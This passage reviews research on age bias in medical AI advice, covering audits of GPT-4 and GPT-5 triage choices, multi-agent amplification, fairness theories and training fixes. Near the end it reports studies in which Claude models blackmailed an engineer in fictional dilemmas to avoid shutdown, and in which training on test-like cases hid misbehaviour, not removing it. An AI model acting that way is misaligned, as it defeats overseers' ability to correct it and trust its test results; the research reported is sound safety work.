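A model's preference can match the public's and still be unfair. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites a survey in which 94% of respondents would save a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old, and 80% would save a 35-year-old over a 60-year-old. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* cites a Swedish study whose participants would on average sacrifice 35 people aged 70 to save one aged 30. Dickerson and colleagues brought smaller models closer to human judgments by training them on 3,960 human choices. A developer who used this method to make a model fairer to older patients could easily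 make it less fair to them.

### Saving one life with GPT-4

*Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, tested explicit life-and-death choices. GPT-4 played a physician with too few supplies who could save only one of eight patients. Four patients were 16 and four were 75, and each age group had a Black female, a Black male, a White female and a White male patient. The prompt described all eight as equally likely to survive the acute illness. The researchers ran the prompt 1,000 times for each kind of physician, shuffling the list of patients each time.

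When the prompt described the physician only as a physician, GPT-4 saved a 16-year-old 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also chose White patients 70% of the time and male patients 58% of the time. A year later, the GPT-5 audit also found that older patients came last, but it found the opposite preferences for race and sex. The tasks were too different to show that newer models in general have reversed these two preferences.

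Changing the identity of the physician GPT-4 played could reverse its preference about race but not its preference for younger patients. As a Black physician, it almost always saved a Black patient, and as a White physician it usually saved a White one. Under every identity, it saved a 16-year-old at least three quarters of the time. It saved a 75-year-old most often as a conservative Republican, in 23% of runs.

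Ayoub and colleagues argue that the answers should have been equal across patients, since the prompt gave no information about other illnesses or long-term survival. That is reasonable for race and sex but too strong for age, because a 16-year-old who survives can expect decades more of life than a 75-year-old. The study shows a strong preference for younger patients but doesn't explain it.

### When several models discuss the choice

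Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work on a problem together. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) found that this tended to make preferences more extreme, although the copies might be expected to correct one another's errors. They arranged four agents in a chain, and each read the earlier agents' reasoning before dividing 100% among three people.

In one example, copies of the model Qwen-Max decided which of three patients, aged 50, 80 and 90, should get a kidney. All three had a close donor match, generally good health and strong family support.

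| Agent, in order | Patient aged 50 | Patient aged 80 | Patient aged 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Analyst | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Reflector | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Summarizer | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The first agent argued that a younger patient would probably live longer with the kidney. The second repeated that argument almost word for word and cut the 90-year-old's share to zero. The third, which was supposed to evaluate the earlier analyses, called them reasonable. The fourth took the others' agreement as a sign that age was critical. No agent added new evidence about the patients, so all four opinions rested on the first agent's argument.

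The example shows how a preference can grow stronger, but not how often this happens. The prompt also encouraged the argument by telling the agents to consider age, race and gender. Across 70 scenarios, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to favor younger people, women and Black people, but most of the scenarios weren't medical. When Li and colleagues added a sentence to a visa decision saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favored the youngest applicant. Their choices had been balanced without that sentence. A passing remark about age in a hospital document might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested that.

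### Is it fair to prefer the younger patient?

If two patients would gain the same number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the usual efficiency argument gives no reason to choose the younger one. Economists often measure benefit in QALYs, which count a year of life for more when the person is in better health. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) treats the reason for choosing the younger patient in such cases as a question separate from efficiency. The main answers appeal to fairness over a whole life.

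In *Intergenerational Equity*, the British health economist Williams (1997) describes the "fair innings" argument, a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as 70 years. In this view, people who die earlier have been cheated, and people who live longer are "living on borrowed time". Williams applied this to himself. *One and done?* quotes his view that older people should not expect as much to be spent on them as on someone who would gain the same benefit but is unlikely ever to reach their age. This supports choosing a 60-year-old over a 90-year-old.

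**Equal value of remaining life.** The philosopher John Harris objects that a life is valuable because the person living it wants to go on. In a passage quoted in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, he argues that nobody else needs to know or judge that person's reasons. A 90-year-old who wants to live therefore has as strong a claim as anyone else, and the audited preference is unfair if each person's wish to live deserves equal respect. According to *A qualitative study to understand public views*, Harris was also the first to present the opposing fair innings argument, which Williams later extended to cover quality of life.

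In his prudential lifespan account, the philosopher Norman Daniels considers how one person would plan care over a whole life, instead of weighing young people against old people. That person might accept less life-saving care in old age in return for a better chance of reaching it. Since everyone ages, a rule like this can treat people differently at different ages without treating them unequally over their lives. But Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health*, explains that Daniels also requires fairness between generations, so that each gets roughly similar benefits for what it contributes. A 90-year-old who lost a place to a younger patient in 2025 because of a model's preference had no such model giving her priority when she was 30. Daniels's argument could justify a public scheme that applies throughout people's lives, but it gives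 little support to an unplanned preference in a language model.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, propose a "complete lives" system that combines priority for younger people with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries between roughly equal patients. In public health emergencies, they also allow priority for people whose work saves others. The system gives the best chance to people aged about 15 to 40, who have begun to form long-term plans but have not had time to carry them out. Infants and older people get a lower chance. They argue that this is not ageist, because everyone who is 65 was once 25. They write that treating older people differently because of stereotypes or falsehoods would be ageist.

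Davies doubts that old age is a reliable sign of having had a good life. Poverty, illness or discrimination may have left a 70-year-old with fewer good experiences than some 34-year-olds have had. He also distinguishes giving the young extra priority from giving the old reduced priority. The GPT-5 results look like the latter, since the model's choices hardly distinguished 30-year-olds from 60-year-olds.

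| View | Choosing a 60-year-old over a 90-year-old who would benefit equally | Treating a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old alike |
|---|---|---|
| Fair innings | Acceptable | Acceptable if only passing the normal span counts, but not if claims grow with the years a person would fall short |
| Equal value of remaining life | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Prudential lifespan | Acceptable only within a fair lifelong scheme | Depends on the scheme |
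| Complete lives | Acceptable for scarce life-saving care | Unfair, because the 30-year-old should have priority |

Even the views that favor younger patients apply poorly to the GPT-5 audit, because they mainly concern lifesaving care and none of the audit's seven scenarios involved it. Davies notes that fairness over a lifetime does not obviously justify favoring younger patients for other care, since a young patient who goes without it may still live to old age. Persad and colleagues consider it premature to apply their system to health care as a whole. A prudent planner might even save home monitoring and social work support for old age, when they are likely to be most useful.

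### A rule that nobody chose

*Systemising triage* reviews guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic that disagree about age. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society gave priority to younger patients when clinical priority was similar, because they had lived through fewer stages of life. A Belgian ethics committee and the Spanish health ministry rejected that rule, and the ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity. A model that favors younger patients would roughly follow the Australian and New Zealand policy but violate the Spanish one, and hospital staff in either place might not know about the preference.

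Supporters of age priority also insist that it be open. Williams thought economists should make the factors behind such decisions accessible and transparent (Mason and Towse, 2008, *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*). Persad and colleagues require rules that the public can understand, discuss and revise. They criticize doctors who kept old or ill people off transplant waiting lists while claiming that an operation would harm them. People who agree with Harris have a further reason to want openness, because they cannot challenge a preference they don't know about.

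Doctors are not always open about age either. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* found that chronological age was the only significant factor linked to patients not being admitted. But a hospital can ask a doctor for reasons and get a second opinion from a colleague with different habits, whereas a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's preference, as the Qwen-Max agents did.

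A numerical score can make the preference even harder to notice. The GPT-5 model scored 90-year-olds about five points lower than 60-year-olds, and a nurse who saw scores of 71 and 76 could easily read the gap as a difference in medical urgency. Gandhi and Balas suggest having clinicians check the medical reasons before they see any score.

People are often less sure about these choices than a score implies. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and 17 wanted AI used only cautiously and with substantial human oversight. If a hospital concludes that two patients have equal claims, it can draw lots between them, but language models rarely chose this option even when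 researchers offered it.

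## Is historical undertreatment the cause of what the audits found?

Historical undertreatment may be part of the cause, but no audit has shown that it is. An age gap in a model's answers does not show what caused it. The gap could also come from correct reasoning about prognosis, limited trial evidence, moral views about age, stereotypes of old age or habits from post-training. Several of these causes could affect the same model.

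### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. A base model is a language model before post-training.

| Possible source of the age gap | What it predicts | Audit results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Copied medical practice | Sudden drops at the same ages and for the same treatments as among doctors | Fewer operations but more emergency referrals for older patients, roughly as among doctors |
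| Correct inference about prognosis | A smooth slope that disappears once the case states frailty and life expectancy | Less surgery for older voices and more urgent advice about headaches, in cases that did not vary fitness |
| Gaps in trial evidence | Hesitation where trials left older people out, but not where good trials exist, as for blood pressure drugs after 80 | None clearly, because no audit compared the two kinds of treatment |
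| Moral views about age | A preference for younger patients when care is scarce, but no gap when one patient asks for advice | Younger patients usually chosen for kidneys and other scarce care |
| Stereotypes of old age | Gaps outside medicine too, and in response to indirect signs of age | Less surgery for older voices |
| Habits from post-training | A gap that appears or grows between the base model and the finished one | None, because no medical audit compared the two |

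Most of the results fit more than one explanation. In *MedVoiceBias*, for example, models recommended surgery less often for patients with older voices. This could come from copying doctors' past practice, from stereotypes or from a reasonable guess about surgical risk.

A sudden drop at 80 would be evidence against the prognosis explanation, but it would not prove that the model had copied doctors' decisions, because guidelines with age cutoffs or general writing about people "in their eighties" could have the same effect. Copying would be the most likely explanation if the model's drops matched those of doctors for each treatment, appearing at 80 for bypass surgery and at 70 for radiotherapy, even for high-risk tumors, but not at all for resuscitation. A gradual decline would not rule out copying, because doctors may also become steadily more cautious as patients age.

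### Evidence from choices between patients

GPT-5 ranked 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds even though Gandhi and Balas had told it that both had the same prognosis and expected benefit, so correct inference about prognosis does not easily explain the ranking.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model divided its recommendation between two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment succeeded. Person A's chance of success was 85%, and Person B's was slightly lower (82.5% or 78.75%). Each model then received one more sentence about the patients and answered again. If the sentence described Person B as a caregiver or as coming from a lower-income background, the models shifted their recommendations toward Person B. If it described Person A as a younger adult and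 Person B as an older one, they tended to shift toward Person A.

These results weaken the prognosis explanation but don't rule it out. As with GPT-5, the models may have ignored the stated benefit, since 20 QALYs is more than many older people could expect. The test may also have created some of the effect, since repeating a question with one new fact suggests that the fact matters. When Gibson and colleagues hid a model's earlier answer, the added sentence usually had less effect.

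Moral views fit these choices better. *Which factors should be included in triage?* reports a survey of 763 people in the UK who chose between two patients with the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. Large majorities chose a 55-year-old over a 71-year-old or an 82-year-old, and a 66-year-old over an 82-year-old. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65% of respondents preferred to toss a coin. A model could learn such a preference from ordinary writing about fairness, without being trained on clinical notes. However, people with these views would presumably also favor a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old, which GPT-5 hardly did. Views about sharing scarce care also give no reason to recommend less surgery when only one patient is being considered.

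Stereotypes could affect both kinds of decision, but this is difficult to show. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) had ten models match favorable and unfavorable words with social groups. One of the 24 tests concerned age. All ten models made stereotyped associations overall, though most had been through safety training.

Jia and colleagues state in their abstract that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory medical decisions. But their odds ratios are well below 1 (0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race), which means stronger associations went with fewer discriminatory decisions. They suggest that obvious bias may trigger safety training while subtler bias gets past it. Finding that a model associates old age with weakness would therefore not show that the association makes it recommend less treatment.

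### How slanted notes change a model's advice

The closest evidence that models take on the slant of clinical writing comes from studies of stigmatizing language, which casts doubt on patients, blames them or disparages them. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then reworded up to 21 passages in each note to make them stigmatizing, but kept vital signs and test results the same. For example, a man still has severe pain in one neutral note, but insists that he does in the stigmatizing version.

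The models chose from four plans of care, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least intensive to 100 for the most. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence changed their decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Language that doubted the patient's symptoms lowered the treatment scores most. The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races, but these made far less difference than the wording.

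Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors also gave less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. This similarity suggests that models learned the response from human writing, but does not prove it, because the researchers changed the notes the models read, not their training text. Some of the rewording also changed the facts. A patient who sometimes needed more oxycodone than prescribed became one who frequently overused it and ran out early, and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently. The scoring also treats the most intensive plan as the best, which is not always true.

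Philip Jarrett and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by comparing models' choices with what later happened to real emergency patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, the models picked the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

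Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the researchers then added single details of 18 kinds to the records and made 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent emergency visitor turned a model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording caused harmful shifts more often than neutral wording of the same idea, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

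Neither study focuses on age. Age was among the details in the triage study, but the main findings concern frequent visits, psychiatric history and wording.

Both studies do suggest that past undertreatment could influence a model's advice even if the model never learned it in training. Suppose a hospital gives a model the record of a fit 82-year-old, in which an earlier doctor wrote that she is too old for chemotherapy. The model might accept that judgment, as it seems to accept other slanted remarks. Researchers could test this by adding the remark to one of two otherwise identical records.

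### Why the age gap may keep its familiar direction

Many newer models favor women and non-White patients, as GPT-5 did in the audit by Gandhi and Balas. If they simply copied the inequalities of medicine, they should favor White patients and men, as GPT-4 did when it chose whom to save. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), a blog report on teams of AI models in emergency triage, describes a test in which adding the word "Black" to a case raised its assigned urgency in 57 of 60 runs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covered six models and three tasks, found 22 gender biases, all favoring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favoring minority groups. Gibson and colleagues, however, found no meaningful effect of sex in any of their four models.

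One hypothesis is that developers have used post-training to counter racism and sexism more than ageism, which could have reversed the earlier race and sex gaps while leaving the age gap in place. No audit has confirmed this. Gandhi and Balas say their design cannot show whether GPT-5's preferences came from its training text, its post-training, its interpretation of the prompt or something else, and they warn against attributing the preferences to post-training specifically.

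Research on hiring offers some indirect support. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that post-training increased preferences for women and Black candidates but also the penalty for disabled candidates. Post-training therefore does not favor every disadvantaged group, and older people may be another exception.

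Post-training may also change models' statements about age more than their choices. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models rejected the claim that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and nine tended to favor older workers overall. Yet in another hiring study, post-training made most models less likely to choose older applicants. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a similar split for race. Models show little prejudice when a prompt names a person's race but substantial bias when dialect implies it.

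The age gap could persist even if developers did not neglect ageism. Many people think it is fair to choose between patients by age but not by race. In *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, 68.9% chose to toss a coin for a ventilator when two patients of different races had the same chance of survival. Graders with such views might mark down a reply that prefers one race but accept one that prefers the younger patient. Age is also useful in medicine, so training that rewards correct medical answers will often reward attention to it. A model could then continue to rely on age where it should not.

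### Experiments that could identify the cause

The simplest experiment would apply the threshold test to several treatments and compare any drops in a model's recommendations with those found among doctors. Researchers would then repeat the test with the patient's frailty and life expectancy stated. None of the audits of treatment advice has done this, and the ages they compared are too far apart to show a drop at a particular birthday.

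*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared how models treat age before and after post-training, though in hiring rather than medicine. Ten openly available models chose between pairs of job applicants in 76 occupations, whose graduation dates implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. For the Olmo models, whose developer releases versions from different stages of post-training, the researchers traced the shift to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing qualified applicants.

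This is the best evidence so far that post-training can worsen a model's age bias. However, applicants aged 45 to 58 are young compared with the patients of most concern, and age means something different to an employer than to a doctor. Bone and colleagues also cite Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the original training text influences models' biases more than post-training does.

A gap that grows during post-training may still come from the pretraining text. Suppose a base model chooses almost at random, recommending treatment to 55% of 60-year-olds and 50% of 85-year-olds. If post-training makes the model more decisive, as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 would, the rates become 69% and 50%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 19, even though the model learned nothing new about age. To tell whether this has happened, researchers should check whether the effect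 of age grows more than the effects of relevant facts such as frailty.

They should also test the model after each stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) did this for gender, using stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds that a model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model, and by the last stage they were 3.14 times. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted throughout. Post-training can therefore add a new preference without removing an old association, and both could affect advice to older patients.

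Researchers could test the influence of past practice more directly by training otherwise identical models on medical text that ends in different years. For example, the evidence on blood pressure drugs for patients aged 80 and over changed when the HYVET trial was published in 2008. If a model trained on text up to 2005 advised against the drugs and one trained on text up to 2015 recommended them, general stereotypes of old age would be unlikely to explain the difference, because they change slowly. But both practice and trial evidence changed after HYVET. To separate their effects, researchers would also need a treatment for which doctors kept their old habits for years after the evidence changed. No such experiment on age appears to have been published.

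The most direct test would be to continue training one copy of a base model on hospital notes and another on the same amount of other medical text, then compare their advice for fit and frail patients of different ages. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They compared several ways of using language models for emergency triage, including continued training, but tested for bias by sex and race, not age.

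Researchers would have more control with invented notes than with real ones. They could write notes for the two invented hospitals described earlier, which treat the same share of each age group, although the first decides by frailty and the second by age. They could then train one copy of a model on each hospital's notes. If the second copy recommended less treatment for fit 80-year-olds than the first, the difference would have to come from the doctors' decisions in the notes. That would prove that a model can learn undertreatment from records, but not that ChatGPT or any other commercial model did. Only the developers of those models have the training data and earlier versions needed to find out.

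## Can training data and training goals be changed to remove the bias?

Developers can probably reduce a model's age bias by changing its training data, the outcome it is trained to predict, or the answers that training rewards. Some of these changes could replace undertreatment with overtreatment. No published study appears to have tested any of them on age bias in treatment advice, so the evidence for them comes from studies of cancer patients and from attempts to correct other faults in models.

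### Training on outcomes instead of decisions

The most direct change is to train a program on how patients fared instead of on what their doctors did. In the racial bias study by Obermeyer and colleagues, training the program to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. For treatment advice, the ideal target is the benefit B(x), the difference a treatment makes to patients with characteristics x. A program that estimated this benefit well would recommend treatment for the fit 80-year-olds who stand to gain from it, even if doctors had rarely treated such patients.

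Records never show the same patient both with and without treatment, so researchers have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. If doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others also affect survival, the comparison is distorted, a problem called confounding by indication.

Suppose an operation has no effect on survival, and surgeons prefer to operate on fit patients. Of 100 patients in their eighties, 50 are fit and 50 are frail. Five years later, 80% of the fit patients and 40% of the frail ones are alive, whether or not they had the operation.

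| | Fit patients | Frail patients | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 45 | 15 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| No operation | 5 | 35 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The useless operation seems to raise survival by 25 percentage points. In general,

observed difference = benefit to the treated patients + difference the two groups would have shown without treatment

Here the operation's benefit is zero and the other term is 25 points. If the records described frailty, a program could compare fit patients with each other and find no benefit. Without that information, it would recommend the operation to everyone, including the frail.

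De Boer, de Glas and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of omission of surgery on survival in patients aged 80 years*, found that among 6,464 Dutch patients with early breast cancer, those who did not have surgery were older and had more illnesses than those who did. Of the patients who did not have surgery, 69% were 85 or older, compared with 36% of those who did. Adjusting for age and illness would not have been enough to make the two groups comparable, because the cancer registry did not record physical, cognitive or social function.

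The researchers therefore compared hospitals instead of patients. They assumed that older people usually go to the nearest hospital, so patients at different hospitals should be about equally healthy. One group of hospitals operated on 83% of these patients and another on 55%. Relative survival, which compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, was similar for five years, but after ten years it was 88% at the hospitals that operated more and 72% at the others. Surgery therefore seems to help patients who live long enough to benefit. The comparison is imperfect because patients at the hospitals that operated less were slightly older. After adjustment for age, their overall death rate was 7% higher (interval 0% to 14%).

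A developer could use this result to teach a model that the survival benefit takes about five years to appear, but the result does not identify which patients benefit. When de Boer and colleagues analyzed patients with and without other illnesses separately, neither group showed a clear difference in overall survival.

Timing can also make treatment look more beneficial than it is, because patients who die while waiting for an operation count as untreated. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* explains that the size of this error depends on when patients die and when they get treatment. It could therefore distort a model's estimates more at one age than at another. De Boer and colleagues avoided it by measuring survival from 60 days after diagnosis, by which time 95 patients had died.

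Choosing quality of life as the outcome does not remove the confounding. *Quality of Life After Radical Cystectomy* compares two operations for patients who have had their bladder removed. Patients whose surgeons built them a new bladder reported a quality of life about nine points higher than patients whose urine drained through a piece of bowel. But the patients with a new bladder were also younger and healthier to begin with.

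### Too few treated patients to learn from

Researchers can reduce these errors by describing the randomized trial they would like to run, including who can enter, when follow-up starts and which treatments to compare, then applying those rules to existing records. *Estimates of Overall Survival in Patients With Cancer Receiving Different Treatment Regimens* (Petito, García-Albéniz and colleagues, 2020) did this for two cancer drugs in Medicare patients. Its results were close to those for older people in real trials, while the results of simpler analyses of the records were not. This is only a weak test, because the trials' estimates for older people were imprecise.

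The study also shows that this approach is limited when few patients receive a treatment. Of 9,549 patients who could have had chemotherapy with fluorouracil after bowel cancer surgery, only 204 started it within three months. Estimated five-year survival was 66.6% with the drug and 62.7% without it, but the interval for the difference ran from 14.8 percentage points fewer deaths with the drug to 12.6 points more. Doctors may have had good reasons to use it rarely. But where they are undertreating older patients, developers lack the data they need to correct for it because too few patients were treated.

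Recording frailty before treatment would help, but some confounding could remain. *Geriatric Assessment–Based Stratification to Evaluate Treatment Intensity, Quality of Life, and Survival* describes a planned study of older patients with advanced bowel cancer. The researchers plan to adjust for frailty, but they still intend to interpret any link between treatment intensity and outcome as an association, not proof of an effect.

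Changing the target is also harder for a chatbot than for a program trained on records, because a chatbot learns from text. Its developer would have to estimate benefit separately and then reward answers that agree with the estimates. Any confounding in the estimates would pass into the chatbot's advice.

### Giving better sources more weight

Developers can also keep the goal of predicting text but make current guidelines and trials count for more than old clinical notes. Suppose 90% of the passages about treating fit 80-year-olds come from old notes, and 40% of those passages recommend the treatment. The other 10% come from current guidelines, and all of them recommend it. A model that cannot tell the sources apart learns to recommend treatment 46% of the time. If training counts every guideline passage ten times, this rises to 72%. A model that always gives the more likely answer would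 switch from never recommending treatment to always recommending it.

Giving guidelines more weight strengthens everything in them, including unjustified age cutoffs. For example, a developer who gave more weight to the Norwegian breast cancer guidelines from before mid-2013 would have made undertreatment worse. Developers have to remove or label outdated versions and make clear which patients a cutoff covers, so that the model does not apply a rule for low-risk tumors to high-risk ones.

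Adding cases of fit older patients who did well after treatment could weaken a model's association between old age and poor results. But if every added case ends well, the model may learn that treatment usually succeeds at 85. The added cases should also include frail patients whom treatment harmed and patients who sensibly declined it. The model could then learn to base its advice on each patient's function and wishes, rather than just recommending more treatment to older people.

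Adding training text cannot make up for missing trial results. In the trial that Petito and colleagues used to check their fluorouracil analysis, the estimate for older people was compatible with anything from a 30% lower death rate to a 48% higher one. Training a model on ten copies of the trial report would not reduce that uncertainty, though it might make the model sound more confident. If a developer writes a thousand cases in which chemotherapy helps 88-year-olds with dementia, the model learns the developer's guess about how such patients respond.

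Cancer trials can also overestimate how long older patients will survive. *Assessment of Outcomes Associated With the Use of Newly Approved Oncology Drugs* found this in every case except one use of one drug, but the study had no untreated group, so it cannot show whether the drugs helped Medicare patients less. A model that learned mainly from the trials might overestimate older people's survival too. Developers could at least add training text that teaches the model to tell users when no trial included people like them.

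### Teaching a model to answer alike at two ages

Counterfactual training turns the counterfactual audit into a lesson. The developer gives the model two copies of a case that differ only in age and penalizes it for answering them differently:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × (p₆₀ − p₈₅)²

Here p₆₀ and p₈₅ are the probabilities that the model recommends treatment at each age, and λ sets how much the difference counts.

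This lesson is right when both copies describe the same prognosis, risks, benefits and wishes, since any remaining difference would be clinical ageism, but it can be wrong when the copies give only age and diagnosis. At the invented hospital where doctors assess everyone, they treat 84% of 60-year-olds and 66% of 80-year-olds because more of the older patients are frail. A model trained on equal numbers of both, and forced to give them identical answers, would recommend treatment for about 75% of each group, which is too few younger patients and too many older ones.

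A developer could avoid this by choosing the right answer for each kind of pair, as in these examples.

| How the two patients differ | Decision | Answers to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and 85, with the same function, life expectancy, risks and wishes | Chemotherapy | The same advice |
| Aged 79 and 80, otherwise identical | Bypass surgery | Almost the same advice |
| Aged 60 and 90, with nothing stated about their health | Cancer screening | Different advice, because few 90-year-olds would live long enough to benefit |
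| Aged 60 and 85, with nothing stated about their health | Chemotherapy | Questions about function and wishes before any advice |
| Both aged 85, one fit and one frail | Chemotherapy | Different advice |

Pairs aged 79 and 80 are especially convenient because nobody has to write in an unlikely prognosis. But like threshold tests, they would miss a bias that grows steadily with age. The penalty also doesn't stop a model from advising both patients against a useful operation.

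### EquityGuard's mixed results

The closest published example is EquityGuard, described in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024). It covers race, sex, low income, LGBT+ status, homelessness, illiteracy, disability and unemployment, but not age. The paper mentions age as a possible addition, and age stays the same in its sample cases.

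EquityGuard uses three versions of each case: one without social details, one with a single detail and one with a further or different detail. A model represents each version as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how differently it represents the texts. Training adds this penalty:

max(0, margin + distance from neutral to single-detail version − distance from neutral to third version)

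The penalty pulls the single-detail version toward the neutral one and pushes the third version away. But in the sample cases, the third version describes the same illness and adds only facts such as a low income or a history of homelessness. Pushing it away seems to teach the model that those facts matter, which works against the method's purpose.

Ji and colleagues used EquityGuard to train two small models, LLaMA3 8B and Mistral v0.3, to match patients with clinical trials and answer medical exam questions. LLaMA3's matching scores for different racial groups ranged from 67.7% to 72.6% without EquityGuard and from 69.9% to 70.6% with it. The gap narrowed partly because the highest score, for Asian patients, fell to 70.5%. LLaMA3's average error rate on exam questions fell from 21.2% to 19.8%.

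The results for other social details were much less even.

| Trial-matching score | Without EquityGuard | With EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, low income | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| LLaMA3, disabled | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral, low income | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral, disabled | 50.4% | 56.9% |

In LLaMA3, the gap between the best and worst of the six social categories grew from 26 points to 30, although Ji and colleagues describe performance across these categories as more consistent. Performance for disabled patients fell by 19 points. Disability, like age, sometimes affects whether a patient qualifies for a trial, so training the model to disregard it may have removed information the task required. The study did not test this explanation.

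Adapting the method to age would also require choosing cases differently. The researchers filtered out exam questions specifically about sex or race, and did not change a patient's sex where a trial accepted only one sex. Age is relevant to so much of medicine that a similar filter would leave few cases.

### Geriatricians' ratings and written principles

Developers could ask geriatricians to grade a model's answers during post-training. Geriatricians are more likely than other graders to notice that an answer omits questions about the patient's function or relies on an age cutoff without a good reason. But training on ratings can amplify a mild preference, so geriatricians who want to correct undertreatment could push the model toward overtreatment, especially if they grade only cases of fit patients.

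Research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggests that the reasons given in training answers can matter as much as the decisions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

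Another set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked as well as the largest collection of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered, since misbehavior rose to 19% when Claude did not rewrite them in a final step to fit Anthropic's written principles. A developer working on age bias might likewise get more from answers that explain why an 85-year-old's function and wishes matter than from answers that only recommend chemotherapy.

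Written principles can also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then showed them examples of good behavior. Two models that saw the same examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. For instance, if the examples showed fit older patients receiving treatment, one model might learn to consider how well a patient functions, while another might learn to treat older people more. A document that clearly explains the proper use of age could make a model more likely to learn to consider function.

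Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents taught models the content of Anthropic's principles better than training on question-and-answer conversations. In one experiment, training on documents together with stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of this work concerned medicine. Applying principles about age would also require answering harder factual questions that good values alone cannot answer, such as how much an operation helps at 85.

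### When a correction passes its own test

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on the advice examples improved both the test score and the results of separate automated audits, while training on test-like cases improved only the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. The researchers warn that training on test-like cases can hide a problem without removing most of it.

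The difficulty persists in newer work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Age may therefore influence a model's recommendation even when its explanation does not mention age.

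An age-bias correction could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of patients aged 60 and 85 with the same stated prognosis until its recommendations for each pair match. The model may have learned to use age properly, or only to give matching answers to cases in that format. If the latter, it could still discourage treatment when a daughter writes that her mother is 82 and frightened of hospitals. The developer would not see this remaining bias because the model would score perfectly on the pairs.

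High scores on a known test may also become easy to get. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human direction to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in models. It improved scores on the target tests for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. Anthropic still says the success of such research is enormously challenging to measure.

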